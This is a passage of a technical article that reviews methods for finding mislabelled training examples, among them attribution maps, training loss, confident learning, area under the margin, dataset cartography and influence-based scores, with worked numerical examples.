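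The flipped examples therefore probably included both memorised and unmemorised labels. A developer can find the unmemorised ones without a map, by comparing the model's prediction with the label. A map would be most useful for the memorised ones, because there the prediction matches the wrong label. The paper reports a single range for all the flipped examples, so it doesn't show whether memorised labels alter the maps more than unmemorised ones.

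### A fault that the maps did show

The same methods, applied to the same kind of network, gave a more encouraging result for a different fault. The researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, so that the background alone identified the class. To check that the network had learned this shortcut, they tested it on backgrounds without animals. It labelled 97% of these as the animal paired with that background in training.

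To test whether the maps showed the fault, the researchers compared them with two masks that represent the expected attributions. The first gives full importance to the background and none to the animal. The second is the first multiplied by an attribution map of the background alone. Across 190 images, the average structural similarity (SSIM) with the second mask ranged from 0.78 for SHAP to 0.98 for VarGrad, and the researchers concluded that the maps identified the background.

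Results with the first mask were more mixed. Thirteen of the methods had an average SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad, which had the best score with the second mask, scored only 0.075, and the squared version of SmoothGrad scored 0.063. The second mask is partly built from the method's own output, so a high score with it may mean only that the method treats the background similarly with and without the animal. The paper also gives no scores for a network trained on ordinary backgrounds, and the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues found that maps can highlight a region even if the network never learned to rely on it.

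Even with these reservations, attribution should work better here because the shortcut is a visible part of the image, it affects every training example, and the network uses it to make predictions. A map of the important pixels can therefore highlight it. Flipping a label doesn't change the photograph, so there is no correct region to highlight.

In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) is more pessimistic about shortcuts too. He describes two attribution methods as effective only for "known spurious signals", meaning shortcuts that the developer already suspects.

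### What people did with the maps

Similarity scores can't show whether people find attribution maps useful, so the researchers also ran a study with 54 participants recruited through a university mailing list. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Each participant played the role of a quality assurance tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, four breeds at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and an attribution map. They then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

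Participants also gave a reason for each rating. According to Adebayo and colleagues, participants could choose from four reasons, which were that the predicted labels were wrong, that they were correct, that the explanation was unexpected, or that it was as expected. They could also write their own.

For this experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a larger classifier, a standard network called ResNet-50, on ten dog breeds with 350 training images each. For the model with wrong labels, they randomised all the training labels instead of flipping 10% of them. The table gives the median ratings for this model, a normal model and a model trained with a different background for each breed.

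| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained with a background for each breed | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The paper may have swapped two of these medians. Its appendix gives an average rating of 1.31 for SmoothGrad with random labels, which is too low for a median of 2, and 1.94 for Integrated Gradients. Either way, participants clearly rejected the model trained on random labels, and they overwhelmingly gave its wrong predictions as the reason.

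This is hardly surprising, because a network trained on random labels for ten breeds should be right only about one time in ten on new photographs. Anyone who can recognise the breeds will notice the errors, so the participants did not need the maps. They were also judging a whole model, so the study did not test whether maps help people find individual training examples with wrong labels. To test that, the study would have had to show participants training images with their recorded labels, some of them wrong, and ask which ones to correct.

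The maps did have some effect on the ratings. People who saw gradient maps gave the normal model an average rating of 3.88, while those who saw Integrated Gradients gave it 2.81, a statistically significant difference. When the model relied on backgrounds, most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected. The test images in that condition had the same backgrounds as the training images, so the predictions were probably mostly correct and the maps were the only sign of a problem. Some participants still recommended the model.

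A reviewer pointed out that participants could choose only one reason, so those who used both the predictions and the maps had to pick one. Predictions are the more obvious choice, because a wrong breed is easier to recognise than an odd map. The reviewer suggested allowing several reasons, or showing only correct predictions. The researchers replied that only 6 of 1,130 responses used the free-form option to report a combination. This only partly answers the objection, because many people will choose a ready-made reason that is roughly right rather than write their own.

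Another reviewer found the study "not quite thorough" because it did not examine how participants' knowledge of machine learning or the training data affected the results. The researchers accept that the choice of task may matter, since most people know something about dogs and might rely more on the maps in a field where they can't judge the predictions.

The participants' behaviour also fits a broader doubt about attribution as a debugging tool. A map describes how a model handled one input, and a developer can often learn as much by looking at which inputs the model gets right and wrong. A map is worth the extra effort only if it shows something the predictions do not. In the study, the maps did this for the backgrounds but not for the random labels.

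### From similar maps to a test of detection

In ordinary label cleaning, a developer has only one network and one map per example. Even if the maps for right and wrong labels had differed greatly, that would not have proved the methods useful. The developer would still need a feature that is more common in the maps of mislabelled examples and can be recognised from a single map.

A direct test would measure how well a method detects mislabelled examples. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes the usual design for methods that explain a model by pointing to training examples. A researcher flips a known share of the labels, trains a model and counts how many of the flipped examples the method finds. The researcher can also correct those labels and measure how much the model improves.

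Adebayo and colleagues ran a small pilot of this kind, but with self-influence instead of attribution maps. For 50 examples, they found that a person would have to check an average of 11% of the training set, or about 950 images. They don't explain exactly how they calculated this figure. If it is the average position of a flipped example in the ranking, a random order would give about 50%, and a perfect order would give about 5% because the flipped examples make up a tenth of the data.

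The precision of this result is uncertain. The paper gives a standard error of 5.9, presumably in percentage points, but the standard error of 50 values between 0% and 100% with an average of 11% can't exceed about 4.5 points. The figure may be the standard deviation instead. The researchers called the method promising but warned that it needed significant further testing. They did not apply the same measure to the attribution maps, so the paper doesn't directly compare the two approaches.

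A later paper, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024), measures the influence of an example by training a finished model a little further, with and without that example. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels in part of the training data and tested whether the influence scores identified them. The average AUROC over 40 trials was 0.995 on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, but only 0.758 on FICO's credit data and 0.627 on the Folktables census data. Influence therefore separated right and wrong labels almost perfectly in SST-2 but only slightly better than chance in Folktables. An SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 doesn't show how well a method separates them, because it measures only similarity.

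In his thesis, Adebayo drops the caution of the 2020 paper and writes that current explanation methods "are unable to identify training inputs with wrong labels". The 2020 comparison alone doesn't support such a firm conclusion, although repeating it with the loss adds some support. He then presents other tools, including model guiding, which uses a small set of examples carefully annotated by an expert. It updates the trained model to match the expert's predictions and the features the expert marked as relevant. Adebayo uses it to find and correct mislabelled training examples.

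## Finding wrong labels by the training loss

The training loss compares the recorded label with the model's prediction, while an attribution of the output does not make this comparison. Ranking examples by loss therefore requires only one number per example and no interpretation of attribution maps.

This method is weak because training also lowers the loss on mislabelled examples, and a large network can bring it close to zero on every training example. The result therefore depends on when the loss is measured and on whether the model has trained on the example.

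### Networks can fit any labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the training labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained several standard networks on them. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels and otherwise identical settings, it also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test images. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes.

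The researchers also tested the case that label cleaning deals with, in which only some labels are wrong. They replaced each CIFAR-10 label with a random class with probability p and varied p from 0 to 1. For every value of p, the trained networks fitted the training set perfectly, so they predicted the recorded label for every example, whether or not that label was correct.

A network of ordinary size can memorise labels on this scale. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, this comes to about 103,000 parameters. The networks in the experiment had more than a million parameters.

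Regularisation techniques, which discourage a model from fitting noise, prevented memorisation only in some cases. One network failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when training included a penalty on large weights, but the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of its random labels with regularisation turned on. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still takes this result as the starting point for asking why networks that can fit anything also make good predictions on new data.

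### Correct labels are usually learned first

Loss-based detection works because networks fit some labels faster than others. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels replaced by random ones. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The networks first learned patterns that many examples share, then memorised the exceptions. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, slowed the memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data.

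*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, attributes the learning of correct labels before wrong ones to the way gradients add up. Correctly labelled examples of a class push the parameters in a consistent direction, while the gradients from wrong labels partly cancel out. For example, suppose 100 photographs of dogs share a feature x, and ten of them are labelled "bird". In a logistic model, each photograph contributes a gradient of (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of "bird" and y is 1 if the label is "bird" and 0 otherwise. If p starts at 0.5 for every photograph, the 90 correct labels contribute 0.5x each and the ten wrong ones −0.5x each, for a total of 40x. A training step then lowers the probability of "bird" for all 100 photographs, including those labelled "bird".

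The probability keeps falling until the gradients from the two groups cancel, at 90p = 10(1 − p), or p = 0.1. At that point the loss is 0.11 on the correct labels and 2.30 on the wrong ones, and the shared feature cannot lower the average loss further. To fit the ten wrong labels, the network needs features that distinguish those photographs from the other 90. Very few examples contribute to the gradient for each of these features, so the network learns them slowly.

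The table compares one of the mislabelled photographs with a correctly labelled photograph of a dog during training. The probabilities after the second row are illustrative.

| Stage of training | P("bird"), dog labelled "bird" | Loss | P("dog"), dog labelled "dog" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Shared features learned | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Wrong label partly memorised | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
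| Wrong label memorised | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Ranking the photographs by loss puts the mislabelled one far ahead at the second stage. At the last stage, the difference in loss is 0.01, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between correctly labelled photographs.

There is less time to catch real annotation errors than simulated ones before a network memorises them. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compares networks trained on the human labels of CIFAR-10N with networks trained on simulated errors with the same rates of confusion between classes. It counts a label as memorised once the network gives it a probability above 0.95. The networks memorised the human errors more easily, which the paper attributes to people making most of their mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. A detector that does well on randomly flipped labels may therefore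 do worse on human errors.

Developers can avoid the effect of memorisation by taking each prediction from a model that never trained on the example, as confident learning does. They can also use the training dynamics, meaning how the model's outputs for an example change over training, instead of only its final predictions. The area under the margin and dataset cartography both do this.

### Confident learning

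Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out a procedure that needs only the recorded labels and a table of predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier:

1. Split the training data into parts (the researchers usually used four). For each part, train a model on the others and record its predicted probabilities for the part left out.
2. For each class j, average the predicted probability of j over all examples labelled j. This average is the threshold t_j.
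3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples in a matrix with a row for each recorded label and a column for each assigned class. Every example off the diagonal is a suspected label error.

Here is the procedure on eight photographs, with invented probabilities.

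| Photograph | Recorded label | P("dog") | P("bird") | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | dog |
| B | dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | dog |
| C | dog | 0.85 | 0.15 | dog |
| D | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | bird |
| E | bird | 0.20 | 0.80 | bird |
| F | bird | 0.30 | 0.70 | bird |
| G | bird | 0.60 | 0.40 | none |
| H | bird | 0.90 | 0.10 | dog |

The threshold for "dog" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10)/4 = 0.70, and the threshold for "bird" is 0.50. The count matrix has the row (3, 1) for photographs labelled "dog" and (1, 2) for those labelled "bird", so D and H are suspected of being mislabelled. The model also considers "dog" more probable for photograph G, but its probability of 0.60 is below the threshold for that class. A simpler rule, flagging every example whose most probable class differs from its label, would have flagged G as well. The thresholds matter most when a model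 is overconfident about some classes, because those classes get higher thresholds.

The matrix also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The "bird" row contains only three of the four photographs with that label, so the method scales its counts to total four, which turns one suspected error into 1.33. The estimate is 2.33 wrong labels out of eight, or 29%. Some versions of confident learning use this estimate to decide how many of the least confident examples to flag.

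Northcutt and colleagues proved that the procedure finds the label errors exactly under certain conditions. One is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the correct class and not on the input. Another, roughly, is that errors in the predicted probabilities are never large enough to move a probability across its threshold. Neither condition holds fully on real data, so the experiments are a better guide to performance.

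On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped, the standard version had a recall of 86% to 88% and a precision of 67% to 70%, depending on how unevenly the flips were spread over the classes, so about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. With 40% of the labels flipped, precision rose to 77% or 78%, partly because there were more errors to find. The researchers also applied a version of the method to the ImageNet training set and checked 500 of the flagged images by hand. They found problems with 58%, but these included images showing several objects and classes that overlap, as well as wrong labels.

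The largest counts in the matrix can reveal faults in the categories themselves, which a ranking of single examples does not show directly. In ImageNet, the method assigned 645 images labelled "projectile" to the class "missile". It also revealed that "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, is in the list of classes twice.

Held-out prediction works well only when part of the data is enough to train a good model. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* tested confident learning and a new method on BreastMNIST, a medical image set with 546 training examples. Both did poorly, and the paper suggests that the dataset's small size contributed. The paper's method beat confident learning when the networks had been pretrained on other data, but its lead shrank when they were trained from scratch.

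### The area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, avoid the extra models of cross-validation by recording the logits during ordinary training. At each epoch t (one pass through the training data), they calculate the margin between the logit of the recorded class y and the highest logit of any other class:

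M⁽ᵗ⁾ = z_y⁽ᵗ⁾ − max_{i≠y} z_i⁽ᵗ⁾

The area under the margin (AUM) is the average of M over all recorded epochs. It is low for a mislabelled example, because similar images with correct labels keep pushing up the logit of the true class. Averaging is necessary because the margin fluctuates. In one pair of CIFAR-10 images that the researchers plotted, the margins of the correctly labelled and the mislabelled image crossed several times during training, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

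With two classes, the margin is log(p/(1 − p)), so we can calculate it from the probabilities in the table of training stages. For the mislabelled photograph, it is 0, −2.20, −0.41 and 3.89 at the four stages. The average is −0.87 over the first three stages but 0.32 over all four, because the margin is large and positive once the network has memorised the label. This is why the researchers stop recording before the first drop in the learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. After that drop, networks converge and memorise their remaining errors.

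An AUM of zero would be a poor threshold for separating right labels from wrong ones in CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. In a test with 40% noise, up to 40% of correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. The researchers instead set the threshold using deliberate errors. With N training examples and c classes, they move N/(c + 1) randomly chosen examples into an invented extra class. No image belongs in that class, so the network can fit these labels only by memorising them. The threshold is the 99th percentile of these examples' AUM values, and the method flags every other example at or below it. A second run with different deliberate errors covers the examples used in the first. The two shortened runs together take about as much computation as training one network normally.

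In tests with uniform noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, precision and recall were both at least 90% at high noise levels. The hardest settings were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with little noise. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, removing the flagged images reduced the test error from 43.3% to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for a network trained only on the correct labels. Recall dropped when 30% or 40% of the images in each class had the same wrong label, because a network can learn that kind of error as a pattern.

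Results on real errors are harder to interpret. On WebVision50, a set of web images labelled by search query, AUM flagged 17.8% of the data, and removing it cut the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. The researchers had no corrected labels, so the lower error is only indirect evidence that the flagged labels were wrong. On the ImageNet training set, AUM flagged 2.7% of the images, and removing them did not help. Confident learning flagged roughly 10% of the same set. If 58% of those had a real problem, as in the sample of 500, then about 6% of ImageNet's training images do, and AUM missed more than half of them. Some of these images show several objects, a problem AUM was not designed to catch, so the comparison is rough.

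### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, use the probability of the recorded label instead of the logit margin. They call its mean over E epochs the confidence and its standard deviation the variability:

μ = (1/E) Σ_e p_e and σ = √[(1/E) Σ_e (p_e − μ)²]

Plotting each example by these two numbers gives a map of the dataset. Most examples have high confidence and low variability, and the researchers called them easy to learn. Examples with high variability are ambiguous to the model. Those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and the researchers suspected many of these were mislabelled.

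They tested this on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 training sentences in which a model must choose which of two words fills a gap. They flipped 1% of the labels, choosing only easy examples to avoid flipping labels that were already wrong. Then they retrained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, and recomputed the map. The flipped examples moved to lower confidence, and some also became more variable.

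Next, they trained a linear classifier to recognise flipped examples from confidence alone, using equal numbers of flipped and unflipped examples. On a test set built the same way, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 100%. A classifier that used only variability scored 70%. These conditions were favourable because an easy example with a flipped label has plenty of similar examples contradicting it, and because half of the test examples were flipped, compared with 1% of the retrained dataset.

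The researchers then ran the confidence classifier on the original, unflipped WinoGrande data, and it flagged 31 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the recorded labels. They judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the unflagged ones. The paper describes the sample as 50 examples from each group, which is hard to reconcile with only 31 flagged.

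If 13% of the nearly 40,000 unflagged examples are mislabelled or ambiguous, there are about 5,000 of them, while the classifier found about 20. Its recall on the original data would then be below 1%. For SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other, the classifier flagged 15,000 of 500,000 examples. In the samples checked, 76% of the flagged examples and 4% of the unflagged ones were mislabelled or ambiguous, which implies a recall of about 37%. These estimates are rough because the samples were small and the counts include ambiguous examples, but they show that a classifier can score perfectly on flipped labels and still miss most of the errors already in a dataset.

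### Rare examples with correct labels

All of these methods sometimes mistake an unusual but correctly labelled example for a mislabelled one. A photograph of an uncommon breed of dog has few similar photographs in the training set, so the model gives "dog" a low probability and the loss stays high. Arpit and colleagues saw such cases when they trained a network on real data 100 times, for one epoch each time. The network misclassified many examples in nearly every run, although their labels had not been altered.

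Deleting these examples can do more damage than keeping the wrong labels. Pleiss and colleagues tested INCV, which repeatedly filters the data by cross-validation. It removed more than a quarter of CIFAR-100 and of Tiny ImageNet, both of which are mostly clean. The test error rose from 33.0% to 38.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 49.3% to 56.1% on Tiny ImageNet. The low-confidence part of the map has the most label errors, but it also has many useful examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained models on only the third of WinoGrande with the lowest confidence. These models were right on 77.9% of the validation examples, compared with 73.3% for models trained on a random third. On a separate test set, the figures were 87.2% and 85.6%.

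The logit margin, which is the recorded label's logit minus the largest other logit, is one attempt to distinguish mislabelled examples from hard but correctly labelled ones. Suppose a model with ten classes gives each a probability of 0.1 for a rare dog. The loss on the label "dog" is 2.30 and the margin is 0. Now take a bird labelled "dog", with a probability of 0.9 for "bird" and 0.1 for "dog". The loss is again 2.30, but the margin is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded label, while the margin also depends on the probability of the strongest other class. When Pleiss and colleagues averaged logits across CIFAR-10 examples, the "dog" logit rose above all the others for hard but correctly labelled dogs. For birds labelled "dog", it stayed below the "bird" logit for most of training.

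The margin does not help with a rare dog that looks like a bird, because the model confidently predicts the wrong class. With only two classes it never helps, since the margin and the loss put the examples in the same order. The class thresholds of confident learning offer some protection, as with photograph G, but only if the model's confidence in the wrong class is low. Confident learning flagged sarcastic Amazon product reviews. For example, a simple model that averages the meanings of words predicted five stars for a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b".

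People and detectors can also disagree about which examples are doubtful. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) finds that the errors confident learning reports in CIFAR-10 do not match well with the images on which human annotators were uncertain. In SNLI, by contrast, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about examples with low confidence. Neither result shows whether a particular label is wrong, so a person should look at a flagged example before anyone deletes it. This is especially important if the rare examples come mainly from one group or one type of case, because Pleiss and colleagues warn that automatic identification can create or amplify biases in a dataset.

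### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat methods from 2019 and 2020 as the main candidates. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), for example, compares confident learning with dataset cartography on three Russian text datasets of 2,300 to 49,000 training examples.

Pickler and colleagues made a broader comparison by splitting detectors into three choices: whether the model has trained on the example, how to measure its disagreement with the label, and how to combine the measurements over training. This allowed them to build eight new methods from parts of existing ones. They tested the methods on images and tabular data, with both simulated and real errors. No method won everywhere, but one of the new combinations was consistently near the top. It averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs, with p̄_k for the average of class k, and then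 takes a margin:

S = log max_{k≠y} p̄_k − log p̄_y

A high S suggests that a label is wrong. In the table of training stages, S is 0.02 for the mislabelled photograph and −1.66 for the correctly labelled one, even though the average includes the stage at which the model has memorised the wrong label.

Held-out predictions did not consistently improve detection in this benchmark. For most methods other than confident learning, predictions recorded during ordinary training were the better choice, and they need only one training run instead of several. This is probably because early predictions already reveal most of the wrong labels, and a model trained on all the data predicts better than one trained on part of it. Pickler and colleagues left out methods that use data from outside the problem, so their ranking may not hold for pretrained models.

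Calibration is a simpler improvement. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of its predictions with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Large networks are often overconfident, so their probabilities are a misleading measure of uncertainty. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* that calibrating the model before scoring the labels makes detection more accurate and more robust.

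### Language models as label checkers

A detector can also compare the recorded label with a large language model's prediction. The language model was not trained to predict this dataset's labels, so it should not have memorised their errors, unless the dataset was in its training text.

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on subjective tasks such as recognising the emotion in a text. In the simplest method, a language model judges whether a label is reasonable for a document. A less direct method, Label-in-a-Haystack, puts the document and its recorded label among the worked examples in the prompt, then asks the model to label the same document. The model could copy the recorded label, but the researchers found that its failures to do so were informative about the label, and they used the model's own answer as the correction. They report that human evaluations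 supported these corrections. However, careful people may choose different labels on such tasks, so a correction may replace one acceptable reading with another.

Other researchers use language models to decide what people should check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) does this for two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. People checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS and found errors in about 42% of them. Leading language models were 11 to 23 percentage points more accurate when scored against the corrected answers. The paper reports that directing annotators to the items most likely to be wrong greatly reduced the cost of review. The results show how well language models find errors, but not what correcting a training set would achieve, because these were evaluation data. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models to generate and validate explanations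 in order to detect errors in sentence pairs like those in SNLI.

The training data of language models also contain wrong labels. Preference data consist of pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer an annotator preferred. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score r, and the usual loss is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ is the sigmoid function. If the first answer scores 1 and the second −1, the loss is 0.13 when the label favours the first and 2.13 when it favours the second. A developer can rank preference pairs by this loss as in two-class classification, but memorisation causes the same problem. It is less clear what counts as an error in preference data, because an unusual preference may be sincere.

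These methods work less well on instruction data, which pair a request with a model answer. The "label" is a whole text, and its loss is the sum or average of the losses on its words. Confident learning can't calculate its thresholds or fill its matrix without a fixed list of classes, which instruction data lack. The loss can also be high because a correct answer uses unusual wording, or low because a false answer is fluent and predictable. Ranking by loss alone would therefore put many good answers near the top of an annotator's list and leave some false ones near the bottom.

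## Finding wrong labels by their influence on the model

A network that has memorised a wrong label has a low loss on that example, so ranking examples by final loss misses it. Memorising the label still changed the network, and the example's influence is a measure of that change. It compares how the model behaves when trained with and without the example. Self-influence compares the model's loss on the example itself.

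If the photograph of a dog labelled "bird" is left out of the training set, the network learns from the other dog photographs to predict "dog", and the loss on the label "bird" is high. Including it may lead the network to predict "bird" for this one photograph, which makes the loss much lower. This large difference in loss means the photograph has a high self-influence. The difference is small for a typical dog photograph with the right label, because the network would have learned the same prediction from the others.

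### Influence functions

To avoid retraining the model once per example, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Instead of deleting an example z, they give it a little extra weight ε in the average loss and work out how the best parameters θ respond:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters, and H is the Hessian of the average loss, as in the earlier logistic example. Deleting z amounts to choosing ε = −1/n, which moves the parameters by about H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/n. The loss on any example z′ then changes by approximately

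(1/n) ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The rightmost factor, ∇ℓ(z), is the gradient of the loss on z. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives the direction in which the parameters move when z is deleted, with larger movements where the training loss curves less. Multiplying by ∇ℓ(z′) then turns this movement into a change in the loss on z′. A positive result means that deleting z would raise that loss, so z helps the model with z′. (Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they measure the effect of adding weight.) The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect a ranking. Setting z′ = z gives the self-influence, ∇ℓ(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

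### Residual and leverage

For logistic regression, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (p − y)x. Inserting it twice gives

self-influence = (p − y)² xᵀH⁻¹x

The first factor is the squared residual. The second is a form of statistical leverage, which is high when the input is unlike the others, because few other examples then constrain the weights in the direction of that input.

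The Hessian is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the training set, so it does not depend on the labels once the weights are fixed. An example's recorded label therefore affects its self-influence only through the residual, p − y. The loss, −log(1 − |p − y|), depends only on the same residual, so rankings by self-influence and by loss can differ only because of the leverage.

The table uses the weights (2, −1) from before, with an inverse Hessian of 5 times the identity matrix. All three inputs have a correct label of 1 and a logit of 1, so p is 0.731 for each.

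| Input | Recorded label | Loss | Leverage | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 (right) | 0.31 | 10 | 0.72 |
| (1, 1) | 0 (wrong) | 1.31 | 10 | 5.34 |
| (2, 3) | 1 (right) | 0.31 | 65 | 4.70 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 (wrong) | 1.31 | 1.25 | 0.67 |

On these examples, the loss is clearly better than self-influence at finding wrong labels. The loss ranks both mislabelled inputs above both correctly labelled ones. Self-influence ranks the unusual but correctly labelled input (2, 3) almost as high as the mislabelled (1, 1), and it ranks the mislabelled (0.5, 0) last.

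Leverage helps find a wrong label that the model has memorised. In the earlier example with a third input that is 0 for all other training examples, the model fitted the wrong label by giving that input a weight of −2.24. The example's loss fell to 0.25, lower than the 0.31 of an ordinary example with the right label, so a ranking by loss would miss it. Only this example and the mild penalty on large weights constrain the third weight, so that weight's entry in the Hessian is only about 0.00027. This makes the leverage about 3,660 and the self-influence about 184, which would put the example at the top of the list.

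The same example with the right label has a loss of 0.12 and a self-influence of about 61, also far above the 5.34 of the ordinary mislabelled example. Self-influence can therefore find memorised wrong labels that the loss misses, but it also flags rare examples whose correct labels the model had to memorise.

### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, estimate influence from the training run itself. When a training step with step size η uses the example z, it moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z), and the loss on z′ falls by about η∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′). Adding up these reductions over every step that used z would require every intermediate version of the model. Their method, TracIn, instead uses k checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

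TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i ∇ℓ(z, θ_i) · ∇ℓ(z′, θ_i), for i = 1 to k

At each checkpoint, the dot product of the two gradients is positive if training on z and z′ would move the parameters in similar directions and negative if it would move them in opposite directions. For self-influence, z and z′ are the same example, so each product is the squared length of that example's gradient. The method does not need the Hessian or assume that training has reached a minimum.

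In logistic regression, TracIn's self-influence is the sum of η(p − y)²‖x‖² over the checkpoints. Of the two dog photographs we followed through four stages of training, the mislabelled one has squared residuals of 0.25, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.0004, which add up to 1.42. The correctly labelled one has squared residuals of 0.25, 0.01, 0.0009 and 0.0001, which add up to 0.26. The sum is useful because it separates the two photographs even though both score close to zero at the last stage. If the step sizes and input lengths are equal, the mislabelled photograph's total is more than five times as high.

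To save time, researchers often calculate TracIn only for the last layer. The gradient there is the product of the residuals and the layer's input features h, so its squared length is ‖p − y‖²‖h‖², where p and y now list the values for all classes. Self-influence then sums the squared residuals over the checkpoints, weighted by ‖h‖², which makes it very similar to methods based on training dynamics, such as the area under the margin. A fair test of what influence adds would therefore compare TracIn with the average loss over the same checkpoints, as well as with the final loss.

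### Data Shapley values

Deleting one example can hide its effect. If a training set contains two copies of a mislabelled photograph, deleting one changes little because the other remains. Pruthi and colleagues raise this objection to influence functions, which imitate deletion. Data Shapley values, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, instead measure what an example adds to training sets of every size:

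ν(z) = (1/N) Σ_S [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of training examples that does not contain z, and C(N−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. U(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, measured on a trusted set, which is a small set of examples whose labels someone has checked. The formula averages the gain from adding z over all sets of each size, then averages the results over all sizes. A mislabelled example should have a low or negative value because adding it tends to make the predictions worse.

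The number of sets doubles with each additional training example, so exact calculation is hopeless for most models. In *Scalability vs. Utility* (2019), Jia, Wu and colleagues report that methods based on random samples of these sets could handle only about a thousand examples, and only with simple models. They therefore replace the model with a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the K training examples most similar to the input. For this classifier, a short formula gives exact Shapley values. Let α₁ be the nearest training example to a trusted example, α_N the farthest, and m_i equal 1 if the label of α_i matches the trusted label and 0 if it doesn't. Then

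ν(α_N) = m_N / N

ν(α_i) = ν(α_{i+1}) + (m_i − m_{i+1})/K × min(K, i)/i

Suppose the trusted example is a dog, K is 1, and the four training examples are labelled "dog", "bird", "dog" and "bird", from nearest to farthest. The farthest has a value of 0. The third has 0 + 1/3 = 0.33, the second has 0.33 − 1/2 = −0.17, and the nearest has −0.17 + 1 = 0.83. A dog mislabelled "bird" would often be close to other dogs, like the second example, which has the lowest value. A real bird is more likely to be far away, like the fourth, and get a value of 0.

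Leaving out one example at a time would miss this error. With K = 1, only the nearest example affects the prediction, so deleting any of the other three doesn't change it. In several tests, the researchers found that leave-one-out values for this classifier were about as useful as a random order, while Shapley values worked well.

### Early tests

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on the Enron spam dataset, with 4,147 emails for training and 1,035 for testing. They flipped 10% of the training labels, trained a logistic regression on the words in each email, and simulated a person inspecting the training emails and correcting wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, inspecting emails in order of self-influence found more errors than inspecting the same number in order of loss or in random order. They show the size of the advantage only in a plot.

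Influence functions suit this model well because its loss has a single minimum, and the formula is accurate near it. Emails also contain many rare words, and a word that occurs in only one email acts like the third input in the example above. This may be why leverage helped here, but the researchers did not test that.

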